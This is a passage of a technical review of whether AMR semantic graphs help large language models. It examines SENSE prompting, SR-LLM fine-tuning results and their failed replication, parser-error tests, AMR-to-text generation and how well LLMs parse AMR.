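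Another weakness of the comparison between formats is that the AMR graphs may contain more mistakes than the triples and code. GPT-4o-mini was trained on far more Python than AMR, so it probably reads and writes Python better, and Kumar and colleagues found that general models without AMR training parse text into AMR very badly. RDF and Python also allow any relation name, such as "saw", while AMR has numbered roles and no tense. A fairer test would use a program to convert one set of AMR graphs into triples and Python, so that all three formats had the same content.

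Because GPT-4o-mini wrote the structures, the weaker models may again have benefited from a stronger model's interpretation of the text. Chudoba and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4.1-nano write its own structures. With its own Python code, its average score was 4.5 points lower on PAWS and 5.4 points lower on event extraction than with GPT-4o-mini's code. With its own RDF triples, it scored 2.2 points lower on PAWS but 1.0 point higher on event extraction than with GPT-4o-mini's triples. Structures from a stronger model therefore help in some cases, but this can't easily explain GPT-4.1-nano's 25.6-point gain from RDF on event extraction.

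### A hint with no graph

SENSE, the method in *Rethinking Semantic Parsing for Large Language Models* (An, Si and colleagues, 2024), adds a phrase to the instruction without giving the model any structure. For sentiment analysis, the prompt tells the model to "please use semantic parsing result which can enhance comprehension of the sentence's structure", but it contains no such result. The idea is that the model can already analyse the sentence and only needs to be prompted to do so.

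They compared five prompts on seven tasks from GLUE, an older collection of language-understanding tests. These are GPT-3.5's average score and its scores on three of the tasks. In QQP, the model judges whether two questions from the website Quora are duplicates.

| Prompt | Average | MNLI | QQP | RTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 75.44 | 61.80 | 73.40 | 81.81 |
| "Think step by step" | 75.03 | 56.20 | 77.00 | 82.54 |
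| Parse supplied | 72.48 | 50.50 | 74.30 | 84.11 |
| Model told to parse first | 74.43 | 62.00 | 71.90 | 81.59 |
| SENSE hint | 77.34 | 64.60 | 77.20 | 84.12 |

Supplying a parse lowered the average by 3.0 points, but the hint raised it by 1.9. The hint also raised GPT-4o mini's average from 79.43 to 81.25 and Llama 3 70B's from 79.34 to 80.25.

More than half of the loss from supplying a parse comes from MNLI, where accuracy fell by 11.3 points. Min and colleagues saw a similar drop on MNLI when they gave AMR graphs to GPT-4o. The supplied parse did better than the plain prompt on three of the seven tasks, and on RTE it did as well as the hint.

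The entailment gains from SENSE may come from a reversed question in the plain prompts. The published plain prompt for MNLI asks whether the hypothesis entails the premise, which is the wrong way round. The SENSE prompt and the one that tells the model to parse first both have the right direction, and they have the highest MNLI scores in the table. The RTE prompts were similar. The reversed question can't explain all of SENSE's gains, because the hint still adds an average of 1.6 points for GPT-3.5 and 1.5 for GPT-4o mini when MNLI and RTE are excluded.

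On QQP, almost any encouragement seems to have helped. "Think step by step" raised GPT-3.5's score by 3.6 points, and the SENSE hint raised it by 3.8. Neither gain came from visible reasoning, because the prompts required the answer to be exactly "yes" or "no", which left no room to write out steps or a parse.

The hint also affected how models write. When An and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to paraphrase questions, adding the hint reduced word overlap with the source from 46.4 to 25.3, while similarity in meaning stayed at 85.8. For example, given "What can make Physics easy to learn?", GPT-3.5 wrote "What makes learning Physics easier?" with the plain prompt and "What factors can help simplify the learning of Physics?" with the hint. In English-to-German translation, the hint raised GPT-3.5's BLEU score from 33.4 to 34.2.

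An and colleagues take these gains as a sign that the hint activates the model's own ability to parse. The hint may equally make the model more careful or its style more formal. Testing a control phrase of the same length, such as an instruction to read the sentence closely, would help distinguish these explanations. The researchers tried only one wording of the hint for each task.

Even so, the result matters for experiments with graphs, because a text-plus-graph prompt usually tells the model to consider the sentence's meaning or structure, while the text-only prompt may not. If that instruction can add a point or two without a graph, a gain of that size is weak evidence that AMR helps. The fair baseline is a prompt that keeps the instruction and drops the graph.

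Zhang and colleagues ran roughly that baseline by including SENSE in their tests of Llama 3.1 8B. The hint raised Llama's average over the ten tasks by 0.7 points, while verbalised AMR raised it by 3.5, so the instruction alone can't explain the larger gain. They did not test the hint on GPT-3.5, which gained an average of 1.3 points from verbalised structure. That is less than the 1.9 points An and colleagues got from the hint, though on different tasks.

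## Fine-tuning experiments and a failed replication

Frozen models may do badly with graphs only because they have never learned to use them, which training could fix. On PAWS, for example, a frozen model has to interpret the roles in a graph, while a model trained on thousands of sentence pairs only has to learn that swapped roles usually mean "not a paraphrase". Raut and colleagues, who worked mostly with frozen models, list fuller training on text-plus-graph and graph-only tasks among the next steps.

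Training also adds a source of error. The text-only and text-plus-graph scores now come from separately trained models, and each score depends on settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the model. If the text-only model is badly trained, the graph will seem to help.

### SR-LLM with training

The largest reported gains come from the trained version of SR-LLM. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on all ten of their tasks at once, using about 92,000 examples. They trained one model on text only and another on an even mix of text-only examples and examples with text plus a structure. They ran the mixed version separately for AMR, syntax trees and first-order logic, and again averaged the scores.

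| Task | Trained and tested on text | Mixed training, tested on text | Mixed training, tested on text plus structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAWS | 68.94 | 68.66 | 81.04 |
| SNLI | 35.53 | 36.49 | 54.92 |
| Logical fallacies | 26.21 | 26.77 | 36.52 |
| Event extraction | 78.91 | 79.78 | 81.85 |
| News topics | 76.52 | 75.77 | 82.63 |
| Word senses (WiC) | 66.97 | 69.48 | 74.68 |
| Names (CoNLL-2003) | 75.79 | 75.42 | 76.67 |
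| Sentiment (SST-2) | 75.59 | 77.13 | 83.72 |
| Translation | 29.07 | 26.14 | 30.33 |
| Text-to-SQL | 41.20 | 42.40 | 48.93 |

With the structure in its prompt, the mixed model beat the text-trained model on all ten tasks, by an average of 7.7 points. AMR seems to have helped most. On five of the tasks, adding AMR raised the mixed model's scores by an average of 11.6 points, compared with 6.5 for logic and 2.9 for syntax trees.

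The paper is inconsistent about the format of its training input. According to its abstract, the training used "linguistically described" structures, which suggests verbalised graphs. But the sample training prompt in the appendix and the diagram of the method both contain raw graphs. The gains therefore seem to come from raw notation, which frozen models had handled badly. GPT-4o wrote the training graphs, and the sample is poor AMR. For "It's nothing interesting in unfaithful whatsoever", a line from a review of the film *Unfaithful*, the graph is `(neg / nothing :mod (i / interesting) :arg1 (u / unfaithful))`, which attaches a numbered role to a word that has no frame.

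### What the 12.38 points compare

The abstract reports a gain of 12.38 points on PAWS, but this compares one model's score with the structure in its prompt (81.04) to its score without it (68.66). That comparison can be misleading, because a model trained with graphs may depend on them and do badly without them. The proper baseline is a model trained on text alone.

An experiment by Min and colleagues shows how large the distortion can be. They fine-tuned BERT on 297,000 entailment pairs from MNLI, with text only, with text plus a linearised graph, and with the graph only. They trained ten models per condition with different random seeds, and also tested some models on inputs they had not seen in training. These are the accuracies on MNLI:

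| Trained on | Tested on text | Tested on text plus graph | Tested on graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.84 | 0.47 | – |
| Text plus graph | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.36 |
| Graph | – | 0.44 | 0.74 |

The model trained on text plus graph scores 30 points higher with the graph than without it, but even with the graph it scores one point lower than a model trained without graphs.

SR-LLM's mixed training avoids most of this problem because half of its examples had no structure. On PAWS, the mixed model scored 68.66 without the structure, while the text-trained model, which is the proper baseline, scored 68.94. Using the proper baseline reduces the headline gain only from 12.38 points to 12.10, so the wrong comparison doesn't explain why the gain is so big. The baseline matters more for translation, where the gain shrinks from 4.2 points to 1.3. Averaged over the ten tasks, the gain is slightly larger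 with the proper baseline.

The graphs did not help BERT itself. Min and colleagues also tried a graph neural network, which passes information along a graph's edges, and joined its output to BERT's representation of the text. They then tested all the models on HANS.

| Input | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.84 | 0.52 |
| Text plus linearised graph | 0.83 | 0.47 |
| Text plus graph network | 0.84 | 0.49 |
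| Graph only | 0.74 | 0.51 |

All the HANS scores are close to the 0.50 expected from guessing. With text only, BERT answered "entailment" for about 95% of the pairs. With the linearised graph added, it answered "not entailment" for about 87%. Half the pairs are entailments, so favouring either answer this heavily gives a score near 0.50, and the drop from 0.52 to 0.47 mostly reflects the switch from one bias to the other. GPT-4o also answered "not entailment" more often when its prompt included graphs.

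The new bias produced some odd mistakes. For example, BERT failed to recognize that "Clearly the bankers waited" entails "The bankers waited", even though the two graphs are nearly identical. These models may also have had too little training, since Min and colleagues found that training for more than ten epochs (passes through the data) instead of three improved HANS scores a lot in every condition.

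### Repeating the experiment with tuned baselines

In September 2026, Nguyen and colleagues published an attempt to reproduce SR-LLM's fine-tuning gains and found none. The original code was not public, so they rebuilt the experiment from the paper's description. They used AMR only, parsed every sentence with the parser that Jin and colleagues had used, and trained on the same half-and-half mixture.

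Nguyen and colleagues repeated nine of the ten tasks. They left out logical fallacies, for which Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o write 10,000 training examples. Nguyen and colleagues say they couldn't rebuild this dataset because the prompts were not released. Zhang and colleagues' appendix does include prompts for generating fallacies, but GPT-4o would not have written the same examples again from them.

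The replication was more careful about training. SR-LLM's results come from one learning rate and one random seed. Nguyen and colleagues chose the learning rate with the lowest validation error separately for each condition, from five candidates when training on all tasks together and three when training on one task at a time. This protects against a learning rate that happens to suit one kind of prompt. They then trained with five seeds. They also added a second model, Qwen3-8B.

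The table shows how much adding the graph changed the score. "Joint" means training on all nine tasks together, and "single" means training a separate model for each.

| Task | Llama, joint | Llama, single | Qwen, joint | Qwen, single |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAWS | −0.5 | −0.4 | +0.1 | −0.2 |
| SNLI | +0.4 | +0.1 | −0.2 | −1.2 |
| Event extraction | −0.4 | −1.7 | −2.1 | +1.1 |
| News topics | −0.8 | −0.4 | −1.1 | +0.2 |
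| Word senses | −1.3 | −0.2 | −0.4 | −1.3 |
| Names | +1.5 | +0.5 | −0.3 | +0.1 |
| Sentiment | +0.3 | −0.2 | −0.4 | +0.6 |
| Translation | +0.2 | −0.2 | 0.0 | +0.2 |
| Text-to-SQL | +1.2 | −0.7 | +2.7 | −0.2 |

Scores fell in 21 of the 36 comparisons and rose in 14, with an average change of −0.1. The first column, which is the closest repeat of SR-LLM, shows a loss of half a point on PAWS, where SR-LLM had gained 12 points.

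Nguyen and colleagues report that only two of the 36 differences are statistically significant: a gain for Llama on text-to-SQL with joint training (p = 0.017) and a loss for Qwen on SNLI with single-task training (p = 0.033). At the usual threshold of 0.05, chance alone would produce about 1.8 significant differences.

Some of these p-values don't fit the scores printed beside them. Llama's text-to-SQL gain of 1.2 points should not be significant, because it is small compared with the standard deviations between runs (1.4 and 2.8). Qwen's gain of 2.7 points, with standard deviations of 1.1 and 1.2, should be significant, but its reported p-value is 0.191. Recalculating from the printed averages and standard deviations, with five runs each, gives about three significant results, two where the graph hurt performance and one where it helped, which is still close to what chance would produce.

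The experiment could have missed a small benefit on a single task. When scores vary by about one point between runs, five runs per condition give each comparison a margin of error of roughly ±1.5 points. That is precise enough to rule out a gain as large as SR-LLM's on PAWS, but not a gain of half a point. A half-point gain across all nine tasks is unlikely because it would have shown up in the average.

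### Teaching the notation first

To make the models less likely to ignore the graphs, Nguyen and colleagues first trained some of them to turn AMR graphs back into sentences. The models learned to do this well, and the researchers then trained them on the tasks as before.

The extra stage didn't help. Scores were lower than with text-only training in 26 of 36 comparisons and higher in eight. Llama with single-task training did worse on all nine tasks, by up to 2.3 points.

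SR-LLM's own results include a similar finding. Zhang and colleagues gave Llama extra training on a gigabyte of structures before fine-tuning it on five tasks, hoping that knowing the notation would increase the benefit. Instead, AMR's average effect went from a gain of 11.6 points to a loss of 1.2. They suggest that the model had formed a fixed understanding of the structures, which interfered with linking them to the tasks. Losing the gain after practice with graphs is more surprising if the gain came from reading them than if it depended on some peculiarity of the training set-up.

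### A weak baseline

The two studies differ mainly in the scores they report for Llama without a graph. The table's gains are those SR-LLM reports over its text-trained model. Tasks are ordered by how far SR-LLM's text-only score falls below the replication's.

| Task | SR-LLM, text only | Replication, text only | SR-LLM's gain from structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 35.5 | 90.9 | +19.4 |
| PAWS | 68.9 | 93.1 | +12.1 |
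| Sentiment | 75.6 | 96.2 | +8.1 |
| Names | 75.8 | 92.3 | +0.9 |
| Text-to-SQL | 41.2 | 57.1 | +7.7 |
| News topics | 76.5 | 91.2 | +6.1 |
| Word senses | 67.0 | 76.7 | +7.7 |
| Translation | 29.1 | 29.0 | +1.3 |
| Event extraction | 78.9 | 72.1 | +2.9 |

SR-LLM's largest gains are on the tasks with the weakest baselines. It gained only 1.3 points on translation and 2.9 on event extraction, where its text-only model matched or beat the replication's. On seven of the nine tasks, SR-LLM's model with the structure still scored lower than the replication's text-only model.

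The SNLI score is the clearest sign that something went wrong. At 35.5, it is barely better than guessing, even after training on 10,000 SNLI examples. Nguyen and colleagues point out that even BERT reaches about 91% accuracy on SNLI. Other scores in SR-LLM also look wrong. The text-trained Llama scored 75.6 on sentiment and 76.5 on news topics, while GPT-3.5 scored 90.5 and 85.1 without fine-tuning.

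SR-LLM's results on SuperGLUE, where the baselines look much more normal, also suggest that the problem is the baseline on the original ten tasks. Zhang and colleagues report that adding structure raised a trained Llama's average over the eight SuperGLUE tasks from 87.9 to 89.5. All eight scores rose, but by much less than on the original ten. The largest gain, 4.3 points, was on WiC, which also had by far the lowest baseline. Most of the other gains were between 0.5 and 1.4 points.

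Nguyen and colleagues attribute the original result to "a faulty experimental configuration", but they don't identify the fault. For SNLI, it might be inconsistent label numbering in the prompts. If the scoring program swapped "neutral" and "contradiction", a model that was right 90% of the time would get a macro F1 of about 34. The same mistake could explain why GPT-4o mini scored only 40.6 on SNLI without training. But it can't explain the low scores on sentiment or PAWS, which have two labels and no such confusion in the published prompts.

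Too little training is another possibility. Zhang and colleagues updated the model once for every 1,024 examples, or only about 90 times per pass through the data. They stopped training early to prevent overfitting, but don't mention a validation set for deciding when to stop. Neither explanation accounts for why adding a structure would help a badly trained model so much. Someone could investigate by repeating the original settings exactly, including the low baseline, and checking whether the gain returns.

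Some differences between the experiments also favour Zhang and colleagues. GPT-4o wrote all their training graphs and some of their test graphs, and a graph from a stronger model might contain a better reading of the sentence than a parser can supply. The replication tested only parser graphs. Zhang and colleagues found that frozen models scored about the same with graphs from GPT-4o and from a parser, but they didn't repeat that check with trained models. The two studies also used different prompts and different random samples of training data.

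The replication tested only AMR, which is a smaller concern. It doesn't show whether syntax trees or logic help a trained model, but both helped less than AMR in SR-LLM's own results. Zhang and colleagues don't seem to have published a reply.

### Four harder tasks

On five of the nine replicated tasks, the text-only models already scored above 90, so there was little room to improve. Nguyen and colleagues therefore tried four tasks with longer or more difficult inputs:

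- RAMS, the event dataset on which TSAR had gained about two points from AMR. Each passage has three to five sentences.
- LogiQA, multiple-choice questions that require logical reasoning about a short passage.
- ANLI, entailment pairs that people wrote specifically to fool language models.
- CNN/DailyMail, summaries of news articles, here limited to articles of at most ten sentences.

Each graph came directly after its sentence, between start and end markers. The first score in each pair is for text only and the second for text plus graph.

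| Task | Llama, joint | Llama, single | Qwen, joint | Qwen, single |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAMS (F1) | 50.0 / 49.1 | 49.4 / 50.1 | 44.2 / 44.5 | 48.2 / 48.2 |
| LogiQA (accuracy) | 54.9 / 53.6 | 55.7 / 57.2 | 70.7 / 68.8 | 70.9 / 69.9 |
| ANLI (F1) | 88.5 / 88.1 | 87.7 / 87.4 | 87.2 / 86.7 | 88.0 / 87.8 |
| CNN/DailyMail (ROUGE-L) | 31.5 / 31.2 | 31.0 / 30.7 | 30.6 / 30.6 | 30.7 / 30.7 |

Adding the graph raised three of the 16 scores and lowered ten. The biggest gain, 1.5 points for Llama on LogiQA, amounts to about seven of the 480 test questions, and the graph lowered the other three LogiQA scores. Models trained first on AMR-to-text always scored lower on ANLI and LogiQA than with text only, by 0.9 to 3.6 points.

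These results matter because RAMS and CNN/DailyMail test the kinds of task where AMR had helped smaller models, and the text-only scores leave plenty of room for improvement. ANLI is less informative because a score of 88 is surprisingly high for a dataset built to fool models, and the paper doesn't explain it. The summaries could be at most 50 tokens long, so the test would miss any benefit that appears only in longer ones.

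Nguyen and colleagues also tried giving Llama the graph as vectors, as in the older systems, instead of as a string. The vectors came from either a graph neural network or AMRBART, a smaller language model already trained on AMR graphs. In both cases, a further network compressed each graph into a fixed number of vectors, which went after the sentence.

These versions averaged about 0.4 points above text only on the four harder tasks. That is the best result for AMR in the paper at this model size, but each version ran with only one seed, so the gain could easily be luck. On the nine single-sentence tasks, the vectors did worse overall. With AMRBART and joint training, the news-topic score fell from 91.2 to 74.9, while event extraction rose from 72.1 to 81.7. With both encoders, text-to-SQL scores were 3 to 7 points below text only.

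### Models with 70 billion parameters

Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on the half-and-half mixture, using AMR. Nguyen and colleagues mistakenly say that SR-LLM tested only the 8B model.

| Task | Mixed training, tested on text | Mixed training, tested on text plus graph |
|---|---|---|
| PAWS | 74.74 | 84.56 |
| Logical fallacies | 54.57 | 58.96 |
| Event extraction | 76.51 | 81.54 |
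| Translation | 33.73 | 37.00 |
| Text-to-SQL | 47.06 | 53.84 |

All five scores rose, but this again compares a single model with and without the graph, and there is no 70B model trained on text alone for comparison. The baseline problem also remains, since the 70B model with graphs scored 84.56 on PAWS, while the replication's 8B model reached 93.1 without them. Translation is an exception, since its score of 37.0 is higher than any in the replication.

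Nguyen and colleagues did train a text-only 70B model, though with only one seed per condition.

| Task | Joint, text only | Joint, text plus graph | Single, text only | Single, text plus graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAWS | 93.9 | 93.5 | 94.2 | 93.7 |
| SNLI | 92.1 | 92.0 | 92.2 | 92.0 |
| Event extraction | 67.4 | 73.9 | 83.9 | 85.2 |
| News topics | 92.6 | 92.1 | 93.6 | 93.2 |
| Word senses | 76.2 | 78.1 | 78.0 | 78.5 |
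| Names | 93.0 | 92.4 | 92.9 | 93.6 |
| Sentiment | 96.1 | 96.7 | 96.7 | 97.0 |
| Translation | 30.2 | 31.3 | 31.3 | 28.2 |
| Text-to-SQL | 59.1 | 61.5 | 59.4 | 58.8 |

The graph raised nine of the 18 scores and lowered the other nine. With joint training, the average change was +1.2 points, but more than half of that gain came from event extraction, where the 8B Llama's scores varied by five to seven points between seeds. With single-task training, the average change was −0.2 points. On PAWS, the graph lowered the score both times.

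Text-to-SQL shows the most consistent pattern. With joint training, the graph raised the scores of Llama 8B, Qwen 8B and Llama 70B by 1.2 to 2.7 points. Text-to-SQL was also the only task on which GPT-4 had scored higher with graphs in its prompt. But with single-task training, the graph slightly lowered all three models' scores, so any benefit seems to depend on training on other tasks at the same time. A proper test of this at 70B would need several seeds per condition, and nobody has published one yet.

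## Whether parser errors or unfamiliar notation explain the results

Adding AMR graphs has rarely helped language models. But in most of the experiments a parser produced the graphs, and the models had probably seen little of the notation before. Parser errors or unfamiliar notation might therefore explain the poor results. Correct graphs should improve the results if parser errors are the cause, and models that can read AMR should do better if the cause is unfamiliar notation.

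### Gold graphs on 131 sentences

To measure the effect of parser errors, Jin and colleagues needed sentences with both a gold graph and correct answers for a task. They found only 131, in the overlap between AMR 3.0 and OntoNotes 5.0, a collection of texts in which annotators have marked the names. GPT-4 had to find the names, dates and amounts in each sentence and sort them into 16 types. It scored 60.51 F1 from the text alone. Gold graphs raised the score by 0.03 points, and parser graphs raised it by 1.91.

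The gap between gold and parser graphs is not statistically significant (p = 0.627). Jin and colleagues say the set is too small to detect an effect of reasonable size, but they still treat the small gap as some evidence that better parsing would add little. Even that seems too strong, because a p-value of 0.627 for a gap of 1.88 points implies a margin of error of about ±7.6 points. Gold graphs could be almost 6 points better than parser graphs or more than 9 points worse. GPT-4's loss on PAWS was only 3 points, so parser errors might still explain it.

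A convincing test would have to be far larger. If replacing parser graphs with gold ones changed a fifth of the model's answers, an experimenter would need about 4,000 examples for a good chance of detecting a two-point difference in accuracy. Each PAWS example has two sentences, so a test on PAWS would need about 8,000 gold graphs, compared with 59,255 in all of AMR 3.0.

Recognising names is also a poor test of whether parser errors explain the results. Jin and colleagues chose the task partly because AMR labels some kinds of expression explicitly. For example, it turns "9%" into a percentage-entity node with the value 9. But a parser that confuses the buyer with the seller can still label both names correctly, so the errors most likely to spoil a paraphrase judgement may not affect the results here.

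Their idiom experiment provides a little more evidence, since GPT-4's score fell at least as far on the set built from gold graphs as on the set built from parsed graphs. But the two sets contain different sentences, and the drop with gold graphs could be due to chance.

### Flawed and corrected graphs

Zhang and colleagues found a much larger effect of graph quality. From each of their ten datasets, they picked 70 graphs that were ambiguous or had structural flaws. They corrected these graphs by combining the output of AMRBART, a strong specialised parser, with manual edits. They gave the original and corrected graphs to three frozen models, as raw notation and as plain sentences, and reported the results for five tasks. The table shows the average change from the text-only score.

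| Model | Flawed, raw | Corrected, raw | Flawed, verbalised | Corrected, verbalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −4.3 | +0.4 | −4.8 | +5.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | −3.0 | 0.0 | −3.1 | +2.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | −2.2 | +0.5 | −3.5 | +1.5 |

Flawed graphs lowered the score in all 30 comparisons. Corrected graphs in raw notation changed it by −1.7 to +1.4 points. The only consistent gains, from 0.7 to 5.5 points, came from both correcting the graphs and rewriting them in plain English. If these results are right, parser errors and notation both matter, and fixing only one isn't enough to raise scores consistently. Errors lowered scores slightly more in plain English than in notation, perhaps because the models interpreted the English more accurately.

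This result is hard to generalise because Zhang and colleagues tested the worst graphs, which can show that bad graphs hurt performance but not how often a parser produces graphs that bad. They also don't explain how they found the flaws. If they looked among examples that a model had answered wrongly with the graph, scores would tend to rise after almost any change to the graph.

The corrections may have added information too. To fix an ambiguous graph, a person has to choose one reading of the sentence, perhaps knowing the right answer to the task. The paper does not describe the editors' training or whether they could see the answers. The verbalised versions have a further problem, since GPT-4o mini had access to the original text when it polished the sentences.

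A rough calculation suggests that the results don't generalise well. Suppose a parser produces some bad graphs, which affect Llama like the flawed set, and some good ones, which affect it like the corrected set. Raw AMR lowered Llama's average score on the five tasks as a whole by 3.5 points, which implies that more than 80% of the graphs are bad. But verbalised AMR raised Llama's average over all ten tasks by 3.5 points, which implies that only about 16% are bad. The different sets of tasks are unlikely to explain so large a gap.

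With corrected and verbalised graphs, Llama's gains on the five tasks are also strangely similar, all between 4.7 and 5.5 points. Five points on 70 examples is only three or four answers, so chance should make the gains vary much more. Exact-match accuracy on 70 text-to-SQL questions should be a multiple of 1/70, or about 1.43 points, but the text-only scores of 22.58, 40.28 and 40.05 are not. Averaging that the paper does not describe may explain this.

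### Two sources of graphs

Another experiment by Zhang and colleagues suggests that graph quality hardly matters. They gave the same three models graphs from GPT-4o and from AMRBART, again both raw and verbalised. The scores differed by less than one point in 29 of 30 comparisons. The exception was GPT-3.5, which scored 2.4 points lower on logical fallacies with verbalised AMRBART graphs.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o's graphs are about as good as AMRBART's, but direct measurements contradict this. Li and Fowlie (2025), in *GPT makes a poor AMR parser*, found that GPT-4o's Smatch score was at most 0.60, while AMRBART's was 0.84. If the graphs that Zhang and colleagues compared differed that much, graph quality must have had almost no effect on the models' performance, which is hard to reconcile with the damage that flawed graphs cause.

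However, it's unclear which graphs the comparison used. According to the same paper's appendix, the AMR graphs for these five tasks came from Jin and colleagues, who used a specialised parser. If so, the experiment compared two good parsers, and a large difference was unlikely.

*Putting Meaning Back in Abstract Meaning Representation* (2026) is about using language models to repair semantic errors in parser-generated AMR graphs. Repaired graphs could make larger tests practical, but they would combine the parser's output with the language model's interpretation of the sentence, so a gain might not come from AMR.

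### Turning graphs back into sentences

One way to test whether a model can read the notation is to give it only a graph and ask for the sentence it represents. Raut and colleagues did this with frozen models and gold graphs from AMR 3.0. Llama 3.1 8B did best. With five worked examples, its sentences had an average cosine similarity of 81 to the originals, up from 73 with no examples. The best scores for Mistral and Phi-3 were 77 and 76.

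Raut and colleagues take this as evidence that the models understand AMR, but cosine similarity is a weak test of that. "The doctor paid the actor" and "The actor paid the doctor" mean different things but would probably score high because they share a topic and all their words. A model could also do well from the concept labels alone. Given "want-01, boy, go-02", most people would guess "The boy wants to go". The experiment has no node-only control to show how much the relations contributed. The researchers also warn that the models may have seen these graphs during pretraining.

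Llama's BLEU score, which depends on exact sequences of words, was only 12. Some of the shortfall is unavoidable, because the graph omits tense, articles and much of the wording. But models trained on the task score far higher with the same kind of graph, so missing information can't be the main reason for the low score.

Nguyen and colleagues showed how much training helps by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B to turn graphs into sentences. The models reached BLEU scores of 46.0 and 45.7, compared with 47.4 for BiBL, a specialised system. After further training on the reasoning and language tasks, the two models still scored 43.9 and 43.1, so they hadn't forgotten the notation when the researchers tested them on those tasks.

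Other fine-tuned models have done even better. In *SAFT*, Kamel, Guerranti and colleagues (2025) reached 53.5 with ordinary fine-tuning of Llama 3.2, which has only 3 billion parameters. They then tried to improve on this by giving the model information about the graph's shape, because neighbouring nodes can be far apart in the string, especially when a variable is repeated.

Their method, SAFT, first turns every role label into a node of its own, so that the arrows no longer need labels. It then calculates a matrix called the magnetic Laplacian:

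$$L^{(q)} = D_S - A_S \odot \exp\!\big(i\,\Theta^{(q)}\big), \qquad \Theta^{(q)}_{uv} = 2\pi q\,(A_{uv} - A_{vu})$$

Here A_uv is 1 if an arrow runs from node u to node v, and 0 otherwise. A_S is the same matrix with the directions ignored, D_S holds each node's number of neighbours, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. The exponential, in which i is the square root of −1, records direction. If an arrow runs from u to v, the entry for (u, v) gets an angle of 2πq, where q is a constant, and the entry for (v, u) gets −2πq.

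The eigenvectors of this matrix with the smallest eigenvalues supply a set of coordinates for each node, and nodes in similar positions get similar coordinates. A small network converts the coordinates into vectors and adds them to the model's representation of each token in the graph. The language model itself keeps its usual design. These are the BLEU scores on AMR 3.0:

| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | SAFT |
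|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 53.5 | 54.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 45.5 | 47.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 51.6 | 51.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 50.5 | 51.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 42.7 | 42.9 |
| Gemma 2B | 52.9 | 52.9 |

SAFT's average gain was only 0.8 points, so for most sentences a trained model seems to get nearly all the structure it can use from the string. The gain was larger for complicated graphs. SAFT added 1.1 to 4.4 points on graphs at least eight levels deep. On graphs of whole documents, it added an average of 4.5 to 6.2 points for the three models tested, although they had trained only on single sentences.

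Very large linearised graphs may therefore still be hard to read. Graph size would not explain why graphs failed to help on Nguyen and colleagues' multi-sentence tasks, where each sentence had its own small graph.

### Language models as parsers

Writing AMR is harder for language models than reading it. Li and Fowlie report that when Ettinger and colleagues tested GPT models as parsers in 2023, the models got Smatch scores of around 0.50 at best. Li and Fowlie repeated the test with more sentences and more kinds of prompt, scoring GPT-3.5 on AMR 2.0 and GPT-4o on the later AMR 3.0.

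| Prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 0.14 | – |
| One example | 0.41 | – |
| Five examples | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| One example, with reasoning steps | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| Core roles first, then the others | 0.49 | – |
| Best specialised parser | 0.861 | 0.846 |

Without examples, only 15% of GPT-3.5's outputs were well-formed graphs. A program that repaired faults such as unmatched brackets raised this to 33%. With five examples, 86% of GPT-4o's outputs were well formed, and repairs raised this to 98%. Li and Fowlie calculated the Smatch scores after these repairs, so unmatched brackets can't explain GPT-4o's low score.

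GPT-4o mainly struggled with AMR's special conventions. For example, AMR represents "teacher" as a person who is the :ARG0 of teach-01. GPT-4o recovered 14% of the correct structures for words like this, which need more than one node, while AMRBART recovered 84%. On imperatives, the figures were 4% and 66%. But GPT-4o beat AMRBART at linking some unusual names to their Wikipedia pages, by 33% to 9%, presumably because it had seen the pages in training. A model can therefore get a low Smatch score because it doesn't know the annotation rules, even if it understands the sentence.

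Models learn most of these rules through fine-tuning, which is how the small LLaMA 3.2 model that Ho trained came close to the specialised parsers. Of the four small models in that study, LLaMA 3.2 matched the gold graphs best, and Phi-3.5 was best at producing valid structures.

General models may still struggle to write such notation without training. *Scoring Both Directions* (2026) reports that two Anthropic models could turn Minimal Recursion Semantics (MRS), another meaning representation, into text but could not reliably parse text into MRS. Neither more examples nor extended thinking closed the gap, though the researchers suggest that stronger setups might narrow it. Nobody seems to have published AMR parsing scores for the leading models of late 2026.

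### How far each explanation survives

Unfamiliar notation is still a plausible cause of some of the harm to frozen models. Llama could only roughly reconstruct sentences from their graphs, and in SR-LLM it did better when the graphs were in plain English. But unfamiliarity can't easily explain why trained models fail to benefit. The models that Nguyen and colleagues trained to read AMR turned graphs into sentences almost as well as a specialised system, yet they gained nothing from the graphs on the tasks. Comparing two graphs may take skills that turning one into a sentence does not, but those models also trained on thousands of examples of each task with graphs in the prompt.

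Parser error is harder to rule out. Nguyen and colleagues did not study it, and argue that any method that adds AMR will face the same errors. That is a good reason not to expect practical gains with current parsers, but it doesn't show whether perfect graphs would help. Gold syntax trees helped BERT label roles when a good parser's trees did not, and the same could be true of AMR and large language models. Testing this would require training and evaluating a model on gold graphs for a task that depends on roles, but no such dataset is large enough yet.

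## What models take from the graph

Task scores show whether a graph helps, but not how the model uses it. If the score doesn't improve, the model may not have used the graph, or it may have interpreted the graph correctly but got no new information from it. A few experiments try to distinguish these cases.

### Deleting words from the text or the graph

Jin and colleagues gave GPT-4 prompts containing both text and a graph, and randomly deleted a growing share of tokens from one or the other. They used the 131 sentences with gold graphs, in which GPT-4 had to find names, dates and amounts. Deleting tokens from the graph lowered GPT-4's score slightly, while deletions from the text lowered it drastically. They found similar results on 1,000 translation examples with graphs produced by a parser.

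Both tasks depend on exact wording, which favours the text. One sentence says that a speedway hauled out "four drivers", but its graph contains the number 4, so GPT-4 can't tell from the graph alone whether the sentence had "four" or "4". A translator working from the graph would likewise have to guess the tense. The loss may therefore show only the undisputed fact that AMR leaves out wording.

Removing the text also makes the prompt misleading. The prompt still introduces a text and its graph and instructs GPT-4 to translate "the text", but the space for the text is empty.

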